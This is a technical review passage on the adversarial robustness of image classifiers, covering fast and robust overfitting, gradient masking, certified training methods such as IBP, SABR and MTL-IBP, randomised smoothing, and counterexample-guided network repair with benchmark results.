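With a single attack step, training takes 5 units of computation, less than twice as much as ordinary training. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that one step from a random starting point could train a CIFAR-10 classifier to about 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in six minutes. But some of their runs showed what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD could fall from over 40% to nearly zero within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose.

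A one-step attack jumps straight to the edge of the box, which works if the loss rises steadily along the way. But training can change the loss so that the network resists attacks at the edge while remaining vulnerable inside the box. For example, the network may label an image correctly at distances of 0 and 8/255 but wrongly at 4/255. The one-step attack tests only 8/255 and misses the error, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds it. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks overfit to one-step attacks in this way and have no resistance to PGD.

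The danger is smaller when the box is smaller, because the loss is closer to linear over short distances. The ImageNet classifier of Wang and colleagues still had 50.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 when both stages of its training used one-step attacks. At larger distances, the precaution that takes the least computation is to run PGD on a few batches during training and go back to an earlier copy of the weights if accuracy collapses. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed penalising differences between the gradients at two points in the same box, which keeps the loss close to linear but adds computation.

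### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that during multi-step training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then gradually declines, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Ordinary networks can usually train for much longer without such a decline. Stopping at the peak worked about as well as most of the improved training methods published since 2017, including TRADES. Researchers who compare methods without accounting for the stopping point can therefore credit a new loss function with a gain that comes from stopping earlier.

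To find when robustness peaks during training, a common recipe is to set aside 1,024 training images and keep the saved weights that do best on them under a forty-step attack. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, also helps a little. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.5% to 71.1% in experiments by Wu and colleagues. Many recipes also average the weights over recent training steps.

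The best remedy is more data. With 50 million generated images, Wu and colleagues trained without early stopping, and tripling the length of training raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%.

### Gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of published networks tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 entry has 75.28% robust accuracy. This entry applies MeanSparse to a WideResNet-94-16, the architecture that Bartoldson and colleagues used. After adversarial training, MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, because attacks rely on these variations more than ordinary classification does.

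The leaderboard is no longer complete. Its CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024. The transformer of Wu and colleagues and the ImageNet record of Wang and colleagues both have higher ordinary accuracy than any entry for the same dataset and limit, so neither is among the networks that Bunzel analysed.

| Network | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255** | | | |
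| Wide residual network, Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (twenty-step PGD) |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% (AutoAttack) |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% (AutoAttack) |
| ViT-L/2 transformer, Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% (AutoAttack) |
| **ImageNet, changes up to 4/255** | | | |
| Swin-L transformer, earlier record | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% (AutoAttack) |
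| ViT-g/14 transformer, Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% (AutoAttack) |

The network that set the ImageNet record has a billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of more than a billion images. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best network, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken 250 times as much without the small images and weak attacks of the first stage.

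Ordinary accuracy in these tables can look better than it is, because papers rarely show what the same network achieves without adversarial training. Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 RobustBench networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

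The loss of ordinary accuracy is smaller for the best networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries average 93.7% ordinary accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each, the corresponding gap is 21.2 points.

### Scaling and its predicted limit

Robust accuracy has risen with data and computation, so it is natural to ask how far this can continue. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

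loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. With unlimited N and D, the loss is still 0.48. In their experiments, accuracy was roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss, which puts the limit at about 90%.

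To see whether people could do better, three members of the team then tried to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. The researchers judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. Some were ambiguous, and others clearly looked like something else, such as a different animal. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy is about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

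For some of the remaining "failures" at 8/255, the property is at fault, because it requires the original label for an image whose meaning has changed. Most are real failures, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still valid. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. Their formula describes one family of networks and one way of training, so better architectures or algorithms could change it. The human judgments also came from only three team members, which is a small sample.

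### False gains from gradient masking

A defence can raise measured robust accuracy by making attacks fail without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, because the gradient no longer points towards the nearby images that fool the network. It can happen by accident, as in catastrophic overfitting and in the network from the previous section whose scores are so large that the gradient rounds to zero.

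In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, while adversarial training with PGD withstood their attacks. When a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, they ran the step normally in the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation in the backward pass. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

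Several simple checks can reveal masking:

- **More steps should help the attacker.** If a one-step attack beats PGD, the gradient is misleading.
- **Direct access should help too.** Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven PGD steps left 50.0% accuracy when the attack used the network's own gradients, and 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy. The reverse order would be suspicious.
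- **A large enough change must always succeed.** Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so the figure can only reflect a weak attack.
- **The loss should be reasonably smooth.** *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss around an image for a defence that combines several resolutions of the same picture. The surface is full of spikes, and even with the randomness turned off it has a dip that can trap an attack.

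Errors in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that attacks on the same defence allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated limit. Within the stated limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. Anyone who reports breaking a defence should therefore check that the altered images stay within the limit.

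Reported robustness can be too high even for adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measures the robustness of published ImageNet networks with both a hundred-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. For 11 of them, the AutoAttack figure is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower. The gap can be wider for unusual architectures. For example, spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values, have gradients that are hard to compute and often vanish. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* uses attacks with better gradient estimates and concludes that researchers had greatly overestimated the robustness of these networks, including adversarially trained ones.

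### Perturbations outside the training set

A network trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes PGD training as protecting mainly against the types of attack used in training.

The box of changes up to 4/255 limits each colour value separately. Two other common limits apply to the image as a whole. An ℓ₁ limit caps the sum of the sizes of the changes, and an ℓ₂ limit caps the square root of the sum of their squares. With an ℓ₁ limit of 75, an attacker can switch 75 values from zero to full brightness and leave the other 150,000 or so unchanged. Those changes all fall outside the box, so training only on the box includes no examples like them.

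In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared networks under all three limits. They found that small design changes also improved robustness to attack types not used in training, especially replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. In figures collected by Wang and colleagues, one of these networks has 57.7% robust accuracy within the box it trained on, 47.0% within an ℓ₂ limit of 2 and 22.2% within an ℓ₁ limit of 75. Their own billion-parameter transformer, also trained only on the box, reaches 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7%. Scale therefore helps against attacks left out of training, but the transformer still misclassifies more than half of the images under the ℓ₁ attack.

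A more direct approach is to train on several types of perturbation at once. For each image, the trainer runs one attack per type, then uses either the most damaging result or all of them. With three types and ten steps per attack, using only the most damaging result takes 31 passes per batch, compared with 11 when training on a single type. Tramèr and Boneh tested both versions in 2019. The resulting networks resisted every type to some degree, but resisted each one less well than a network trained on that type alone. They also proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a simple statistical model, because the features that resist one type of perturbation are vulnerable to another.

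## Certified training: retraining against proven bounds

Adversarial training can make a network robust without making its robustness provable. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at 2/255. The network kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not prove local robustness for any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Certified training changes the loss so that the finished network is easier to verify.

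### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the point its attack finds. That loss is only a lower bound on the highest loss in the image's box, so a worse point may remain. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8. The network still labelled the worst image found after 200 PGD steps and ten restarts as an 8, but an exhaustive search found an allowed image that it labelled as a 2.

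Certified training instead uses a verifier's bounds to compute a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the box:

loss at the attacked image ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ loss from proven bounds

If the number on the right is below 0.69, the image is proved robust. But the bound may be far above the true worst loss, in which case training penalises the network for errors that no image in the box can cause.

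### Interval bound propagation as a loss

Gowal and colleagues showed that plain interval arithmetic works well for this purpose if the training schedule is right. Their method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). It describes the interval of each value by its centre μ and its radius r. An affine layer with weights W and biases b changes these to

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The signs don't matter for the radius because each input can move in either direction. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the interval:

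[l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2, where x₁ has centre 0.5, x₂ has centre 0.2, and both have radius 0.1. The sum has centre 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2 and radius 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it lies between −0.3 and 0.7. After the ReLU the interval runs from 0 to 0.7, so the next layer receives a centre of 0.35 and a radius of 0.35.

At the output, each class has an interval of possible scores. IBP takes the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, then computes the usual cross-entropy loss. For example, let "cat" score 3 on a clean photograph and between 2 and 4 in the box, and let "dog" score 2 and between 1 and 3. The clean loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31, and the IBP loss is ln(1 + e¹) = 1.31. The full training loss combines them:

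κ · L(clean scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1 and a box of radius zero, which is ordinary training. It then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the box to its full size. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual widening necessary.

The radius depends on |W|, so gradient descent shrinks the weights that widen the intervals, and the crude bound becomes fairly tight. In one of Mao and colleagues' IBP networks, at most 1.3% of the units could switch on or off within the box, so branch and bound has very few units to split. Computing the IBP bounds takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. At 8/255, IBP training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 18 hours for PGD training.

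### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Training with interval bounds (IBP) can give higher certified accuracy than training with linear bounds, even though linear bounds prove more on an ordinary network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same handwritten-digit network with several kinds of bound. At a distance of 0.3, IBP gave 86.8% certified accuracy, a provably tighter method gave 83.7%, and CROWN, which uses linear bounds, gave 70.2%.

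They also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound would do at least as well as a looser one. The problem must therefore come from how gradient descent behaves on these losses, and they found two properties that make optimisation harder.

CROWN's bounds are discontinuous in the network's weights. Its lower line for a ReLU has slope 0 if the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and slope 1 otherwise. If the interval is −1.01 to 1, the line is flat at 0. A tiny weight change can turn the interval into −0.99 to 1, and the line's value at the left end then drops from 0 to −0.99. The gradient just before the change does not reflect this drop. Some tight bounds are also highly sensitive to the weights, depending on them in a strongly non-linear way, so a gradient is accurate only for very small steps. IBP's bounds are continuous and much less sensitive.

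### SABR and MTL-IBP

IBP's loose intervals still cost a lot of accuracy. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured how much each layer widens them and found factors between 10 and 100 for most linear and convolutional layers. To keep the final intervals narrow, training has to suppress weights that the network could use for classification. Their method, SABR, applies IBP to a small part of the box:

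1. Run PGD to find a point in the box with a high loss.
2. Draw a smaller box around this point, with radius λ times the original.
3. If the small box sticks out of the original one, move it inwards until it fits.
4. Compute the IBP loss on the small box only.

If a pixel has value 120 and may move between 112 and 128, a λ of 0.7 gives the small box a radius of 5.6. If the attack moves the pixel to 128, the box's centre has to move back to 122.4 to keep the box within the allowed range, and IBP covers values from 116.8 to 128. Müller and colleagues proved that when units are more often off than on, halving the intervals that enter a ReLU layer more than halves the average interval that leaves it. Shrinking the box therefore reduces the looseness more than proportionally.

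MTL-IBP is even simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss:

(1 − α) · L(attacked image) + α · L(worst-case scores)

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. Mao and colleagues got their best results with α = 0.01 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 matters if the IBP loss is large. For example, at that weight an adversarial loss of 0.5 contributes about 0.5 to the total, and an IBP loss of 40 contributes 0.4.

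Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a proven upper bound on the worst loss. De Palma and colleagues found that choosing λ or α to bring the training loss as close as possible to the true worst loss doesn't reliably give the best network. They estimated the worst loss with branch and bound and got better results from training losses above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

Networks trained with mixed losses also need a strong verifier. For Mao and colleagues' IBP network at 2/255, interval arithmetic alone certified 54.2% of test images, and branch and bound raised this to 56.0%. For their MTL-IBP network, interval arithmetic certified 0.6%, and branch and bound raised this to 64.4%. Training the MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours, and verifying it on 10,000 images took about 75 hours.

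### Natural and certified accuracy

Mao and colleagues' benchmark, CTBench, uses every method to train the same seven-layer convolutional network, which has over 10 million parameters, and tunes each method systematically. Earlier papers often compared results from different verifiers and used poorly tuned baselines. Three papers from 2026 have since improved on CTBench's results.

Two of them use distillation, in which a network (the student) learns partly by imitating another (the teacher), here an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which pulls the student's internal values in the box towards the teacher's values on the clean image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposes AD-CERT, which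 compares class probabilities instead. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses an automated search over the settings of the older methods and introduces no new loss.

The table gives natural accuracy (on unaltered images), certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The adversarial baseline is EDAC, an improved form of PGD training. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

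| Training method | Natural | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 2/255** | | | |
| EDAC (Mao and colleagues) | 89.2% | 0 of 10 images | 72.4% |
| IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR (Mao and colleagues) | 77.9% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| SABR, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 82.0% | 64.1% | – |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6% | 64.4% | 70.6% |
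| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | |
| EDAC (Mao and colleagues) | 79.0% | 0 of 10 images | 42.5% |
| IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| SABR (Mao and colleagues) | 52.7% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| **TinyImageNet, 1/255** | | | |
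| EDAC (Mao and colleagues) | 46.8% | 0 of 10 images | 33.2% |
| IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 26.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| SABR (Mao and colleagues) | 30.6% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 36.0% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 39.8% | 30.7% | – |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 43.9% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 40.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |

Ten images are too few to measure the certified accuracy of adversarially trained networks. De Palma ran a verifier on 500 images for each teacher network and certified 1.2% of the images on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

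On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network is about 25 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Its certified accuracy is 7 points below that network's accuracy under attack. A better verifier could add at most 0.6 points, because attacks fail on only 36.0% of the images and the verifier certifies 35.4%. At 2/255, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is about 10 points.

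The robust accuracy record at 8/255, about 75%, comes from much larger networks trained with millions of generated images, so comparing it directly with a certified accuracy of 36% exaggerates the effect of the training method. But certified training has not yet produced good results at larger scales. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached a certified accuracy of only 14.1% at 1/255.

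Progress in certified accuracy at 8/255 has almost stopped. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% in 2018, and the best ReLU network in 2026 reaches 35.8%. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned plain IBP, it reached 35.4%. SortNet, an earlier design without ReLUs, reaches 40.4% because its architecture prevents changes in the input from growing as they pass through the network. Progress has been faster on TinyImageNet, where retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.7% and beats both distillation methods.

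A single pair of figures can also fail to show the range of results a method can achieve, because its settings trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy. In their search, Kaulen and colleagues found one SABR network with 82.0% natural and 64.1% certified accuracy, and another with 80.2% and 64.4%. Most users would probably prefer the first network.

A difference of a point or less between two methods is weak evidence that one is better, partly because researchers commonly tune settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search using held-back training images for tuning, the test results were almost always worse. Tuning on the test images doesn't invalidate the proofs for those images, but it makes the certified accuracy too optimistic as an estimate for new ones.

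### What a certificate covers

Certified training does not by itself guarantee that a network is robust. It lowers the average loss over the training images, so some of them may still have counterexamples after training, and it computes no bounds for other images. A verifier must check the trained network on each input, and must do so again if the weights change.

Each proof covers only one box, so even a second photograph of the same cat will almost certainly need its own proof. If certified accuracy is 64% on a test set, we can expect the verifier to succeed on roughly the same share of similar images, but we don't know whether it will succeed on the next one.

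A user could run the verifier on each new image. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, this would average 27 seconds per image on the hardware used by Mao and colleagues. Shorter time limits would help. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds and saved about 84% of the total time on such networks without changing which settings came out best. However, the correct label of a new image is usually unknown, so the verifier can prove only that the network gives the same label throughout the box, and that label may be wrong.

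Training several networks with different methods would still leave many inputs uncertified. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and found 2,350 images that the verifier could not certify for any of them. If the networks' failures were independent, there would be about 35 such images.

Certified training has mixed effects on inputs outside the box used in training. In tests on corrupted images, it gave higher accuracy than ordinary training under blur and noise, but lower accuracy under changes in brightness and contrast. Bound-based losses can also be applied to other regions, and some repair methods apply them to a region chosen in advance.

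### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic certificate and can handle larger networks than bound propagation. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the network gives this label with probability at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, no change with an ℓ₂ size below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority label. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to estimate p, so each certified prediction takes 10,100 runs of the network instead of one. The estimate allows a 0.1% chance of error, and the certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original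 network. Smoothing is also weaker against changes whose size is limited separately at each pixel. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best smoothed classifiers reached 52.0% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.4% for MTL-IBP.

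## The verify-and-retrain loop, step by step

Adversarial and certified training make failures rarer, but neither guarantees that a chosen property will hold when training ends. Counterexample-guided repair is designed to provide that guarantee by repeatedly searching for counterexamples and retraining on them until a verifier proves the property.

### Repair as robust optimisation

Robust optimisation means finding the best solution that satisfies a constraint in every possible case. Boetius and colleagues showed that repair is a robust optimisation problem, because it minimises J(θ), such as the training loss, while keeping the margin m(θ, x) at zero or more for every input x in X.

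Adversarial training minimises the average loss, so small losses on other images can outweigh a large loss on one. Here the property is a constraint, so no improvement in J can make up for violating it.

X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop keeps only the constraints for the counterexamples x₁, …, x_N found so far:

minimise J(θ), subject to m(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

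This problem has fewer constraints, so its lowest J is no higher than the full problem's. If its best solution also satisfies the property everywhere else, that solution is therefore the best possible repair. In practice, training finds only approximate solutions, so a better repair may exist.

### One round of the loop

A typical loop runs as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample with a fast attack.
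2. If the attack finds none, call the verifier. Stop if it proves the property, and give up if it times out.
3. Add the new counterexample to the list.
4. Change the weights until the network is right on the whole list, while keeping J low.
5. Go back to step 1, because the new weights may fail somewhere else.

Unlike adversarial training, this loop keeps every failure it finds.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input and computes

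N(x) = 2 − ReLU(2x + 8) + 5 · ReLU(−3x − 7)

The property is that the output must not be positive when x is zero or less. The verifier returns x = −3, where the output is 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. One way to correct this is to change the weight of 5 to 0, which lowers the output at −3 to 0.

In the second round the verifier finds x = −5, where the output is now 2. Changing the constant 2 to 0 corrects this too. The network now computes −ReLU(2x + 8), which is never positive, so the verifier proves the property on its third check. Two counterexamples were enough, even though the property imposes infinitely many constraints. But the repair also lowered the output by 2 at every positive x, where nothing was wrong, and J should keep such side effects small.

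### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The simplest way to fix a counterexample is to add it to the training data with a correct output and retrain the network. Pulina and Tacchella did this with their robot-arm network in 2010.

A property may allow many correct outputs, so Zavatteri and colleagues choose the one closest to what the network gave. They trained networks that score eight actions of a household robot, and one property requires mopping to get the lowest score when a child is within 0.6 metres. If mopping scores 0.5, vacuuming 0.3 and everything else more than 0.4, the smallest correction moves both mopping and vacuuming to 0.4.

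Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, avoided the labelling problem by generating their images. Their program pastes cars onto photographs of roads, so each car's position is known. They used it to test squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. On ordinary generated images, 98.5% of its boxes were correct (its precision) and it found 98.4% of the cars (its recall). An image counted as a counterexample if precision or recall on it fell below 75%.

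They then added 750 counterexamples to the 1,500 training images. On new counterexamples, precision rose by 14 to 16 percentage points, depending on how they searched for the images. Cropping, flipping and blurring the original training images raised precision by only 5 points.

Patterns among the failures can speed up the search. For example, the detector often missed white cars driving away on forest roads. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the search to the kinds of scene where the detector failed most, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random search. Retraining on 250 of these targeted images worked about as well as retraining on 750 others.

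These searches sample images and prove nothing, so the loop can make the detector more accurate but cannot guarantee a property.

### Adding points near each counterexample

A network can learn a single added point without changing much around it. The verifier then returns another counterexample right next to the old one, and the loop can spend many rounds in one small area. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample. These extra points need not be counterexamples.

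Zavatteri and colleagues collect up to 50 counterexamples per round, correct each one and make 20 noisy copies of it. They keep only the copies that satisfy the property, so a round adds at most 1,050 examples. This takes much less computation than using the verifier to find 1,050 separate counterexamples. The final proof is just as strong, because the verifier still checks the whole input set.

### Penalty training

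Adding a counterexample to thousands of other training examples doesn't guarantee that the network will get it right. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, instead add a penalty to the loss for each counterexample:

training loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −m(θ, xᵢ))

The penalty is zero when the margin at xᵢ is zero or more. Every weight μᵢ starts at 1. After each training run, SpecRepair doubles μᵢ for every counterexample that the network still gets wrong, then trains again. If the margin stays at −0.4, the penalty rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then 1.6. Eventually the penalty outweighs a small gain in ordinary loss. SpecRepair doesn't need a specific correct output to train towards, since any output with a non-negative margin is acceptable.

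### Using a verifier to choose the weights

Retraining can change a network much more than is needed to remove the fault. *Minimal modifications of deep neural networks using verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier to look for the smallest change to the weights that removes it. The method takes the inputs to be corrected as given and solves for the weight changes, whereas an ordinary verification query holds the weights constant and treats the input as unknown.

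They also used the method to test watermarks, which are behaviours that owners build into a network to prove it is theirs. A watermark gives little protection if a tiny change to the weights can remove it.

Changing weights in one layer is much easier than changing weights in several. If only one layer changes, the values entering it are known, so its sums are linear in the unknown weights. Changing a second layer makes the solver handle products of unknowns. Refaeli and Katz extended the approach to several layers in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Their tool, 3M-DNN, repairs a network on a set of inputs where it is known to fail.

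A small change to the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The search for a minimal change doesn't use the original training data, so it can't directly protect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### SpecRepair's results

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with nRepair, DL2 and the method of Goldberger and colleagues. nRepair sends inputs that violate the property to a modified copy of the network. DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss but doesn't check the result, so the researchers ran a verifier on every repaired network.

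The ACAS Xu tests covered 36 pairs of a network and a specification, with a limit of three hours each. Each image test required local robustness within a distance of 0.03 of a single image. The original networks had 97.8% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 58.6% on CIFAR-10. The training data for ACAS Xu is not public, so accuracy for these networks means agreement with the original network on random inputs.

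| Method | Proved repairs | Median accuracy afterwards | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu (36 cases)** | | | |
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues | 0 | – | timed out |
| **MNIST (100 cases)** | | | |
| SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
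| **CIFAR-10 (100 cases)** | | | |
| SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
| DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

On ACAS Xu, nRepair was much faster than SpecRepair and repaired one more case, but it changed the network's advice on about one input in eight, compared with about one in 200 for SpecRepair.

All of the successful ACAS Xu repairs were for property 2, which concerns distant, slow intruders. None of the methods repaired the cases for property 7, property 8 or a combination of five properties. The success rates therefore apply to only one fairly easy property.

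On MNIST, SpecRepair's median accuracy loss was 1.8 percentage points when it guaranteed robustness for a single image. Repairing a network for ten images together lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. With 25 images together, SpecRepair succeeded in three of four cases and accuracy fell to 93.5%. nRepair failed in every case with ten or more images.

The CIFAR-10 network became more accurate during repair, probably because it had not been fully trained beforehand. This makes it impossible to tell how much the repair itself reduced accuracy.

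The loss of accuracy on MNIST also depends on how the repair is done. Boetius and colleagues used SpecRepair's penalty training on a small convolutional network with 97% accuracy, with initial penalty weights of 1/16 and short training runs. They repaired groups of 25 images at the same distance of 0.03, and median accuracy after repair was about 97.5%. The networks differ, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to gentler training, but a loss of several points can be avoided in some cases.

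### Which counterexamples to use

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that repair succeeded more often when their attack searched for a large violation than when it stopped at the first one. An optimal verifier, which always returns the worst violation, might therefore help. Boetius and colleagues tested this by running the same verifier in optimal and early-exit modes.

The optimal mode usually needed fewer rounds on MNIST and ACAS Xu, but each took longer. The early-exit mode was faster overall in most cases. Within three hours, the early-exit mode repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2, and the optimal mode repaired 28. On MNIST, the early-exit mode succeeded in all 50 cases and the optimal mode in 48. Accuracy after repair was almost the same.

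Starting with a fast attack can save more time. On MNIST, a loop that ran PGD first and called the early-exit verifier only when PGD found no counterexample was fastest in 70% of cases, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. PGD found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and sometimes found worse violations.

The best attack depends on the network. PGD generally found no counterexamples on ACAS Xu. SpecRepair's attack, which searches the whole input set, worked well there. However, its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and it gave no advantage on MNIST. Even on ACAS Xu, where this attack was about ten times faster than the verifier, it didn't always make the whole repair faster, because it sometimes led to more rounds or slower final verifier calls.

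For very simple models, the loop is unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues also repaired linear regression models that predict where a key is stored in a sorted database. A linear function on an interval is furthest from its target range at one of the two ends, so two constraints per property are enough, and a solver can handle them all at once. With a permitted error of 100 positions, 72% of the models met their specification after this exact repair. The figure was 58% for penalty training and 30% for adding counterexamples to the data, though the researchers limited these loops to two and five rounds, respectively. The exact method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% of models could not meet their specification with any weights.

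### Controllers and certificates

A controller acts repeatedly, so a property of a single output may not be enough to show the system is safe. A verifier could chain one copy of the network for each time step, but the combined network soon becomes too large. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a certificate, which assigns a number to each state of the system. If this number changes in the right way at every step, the whole path is safe, so the verifier only has to check one step from every state.

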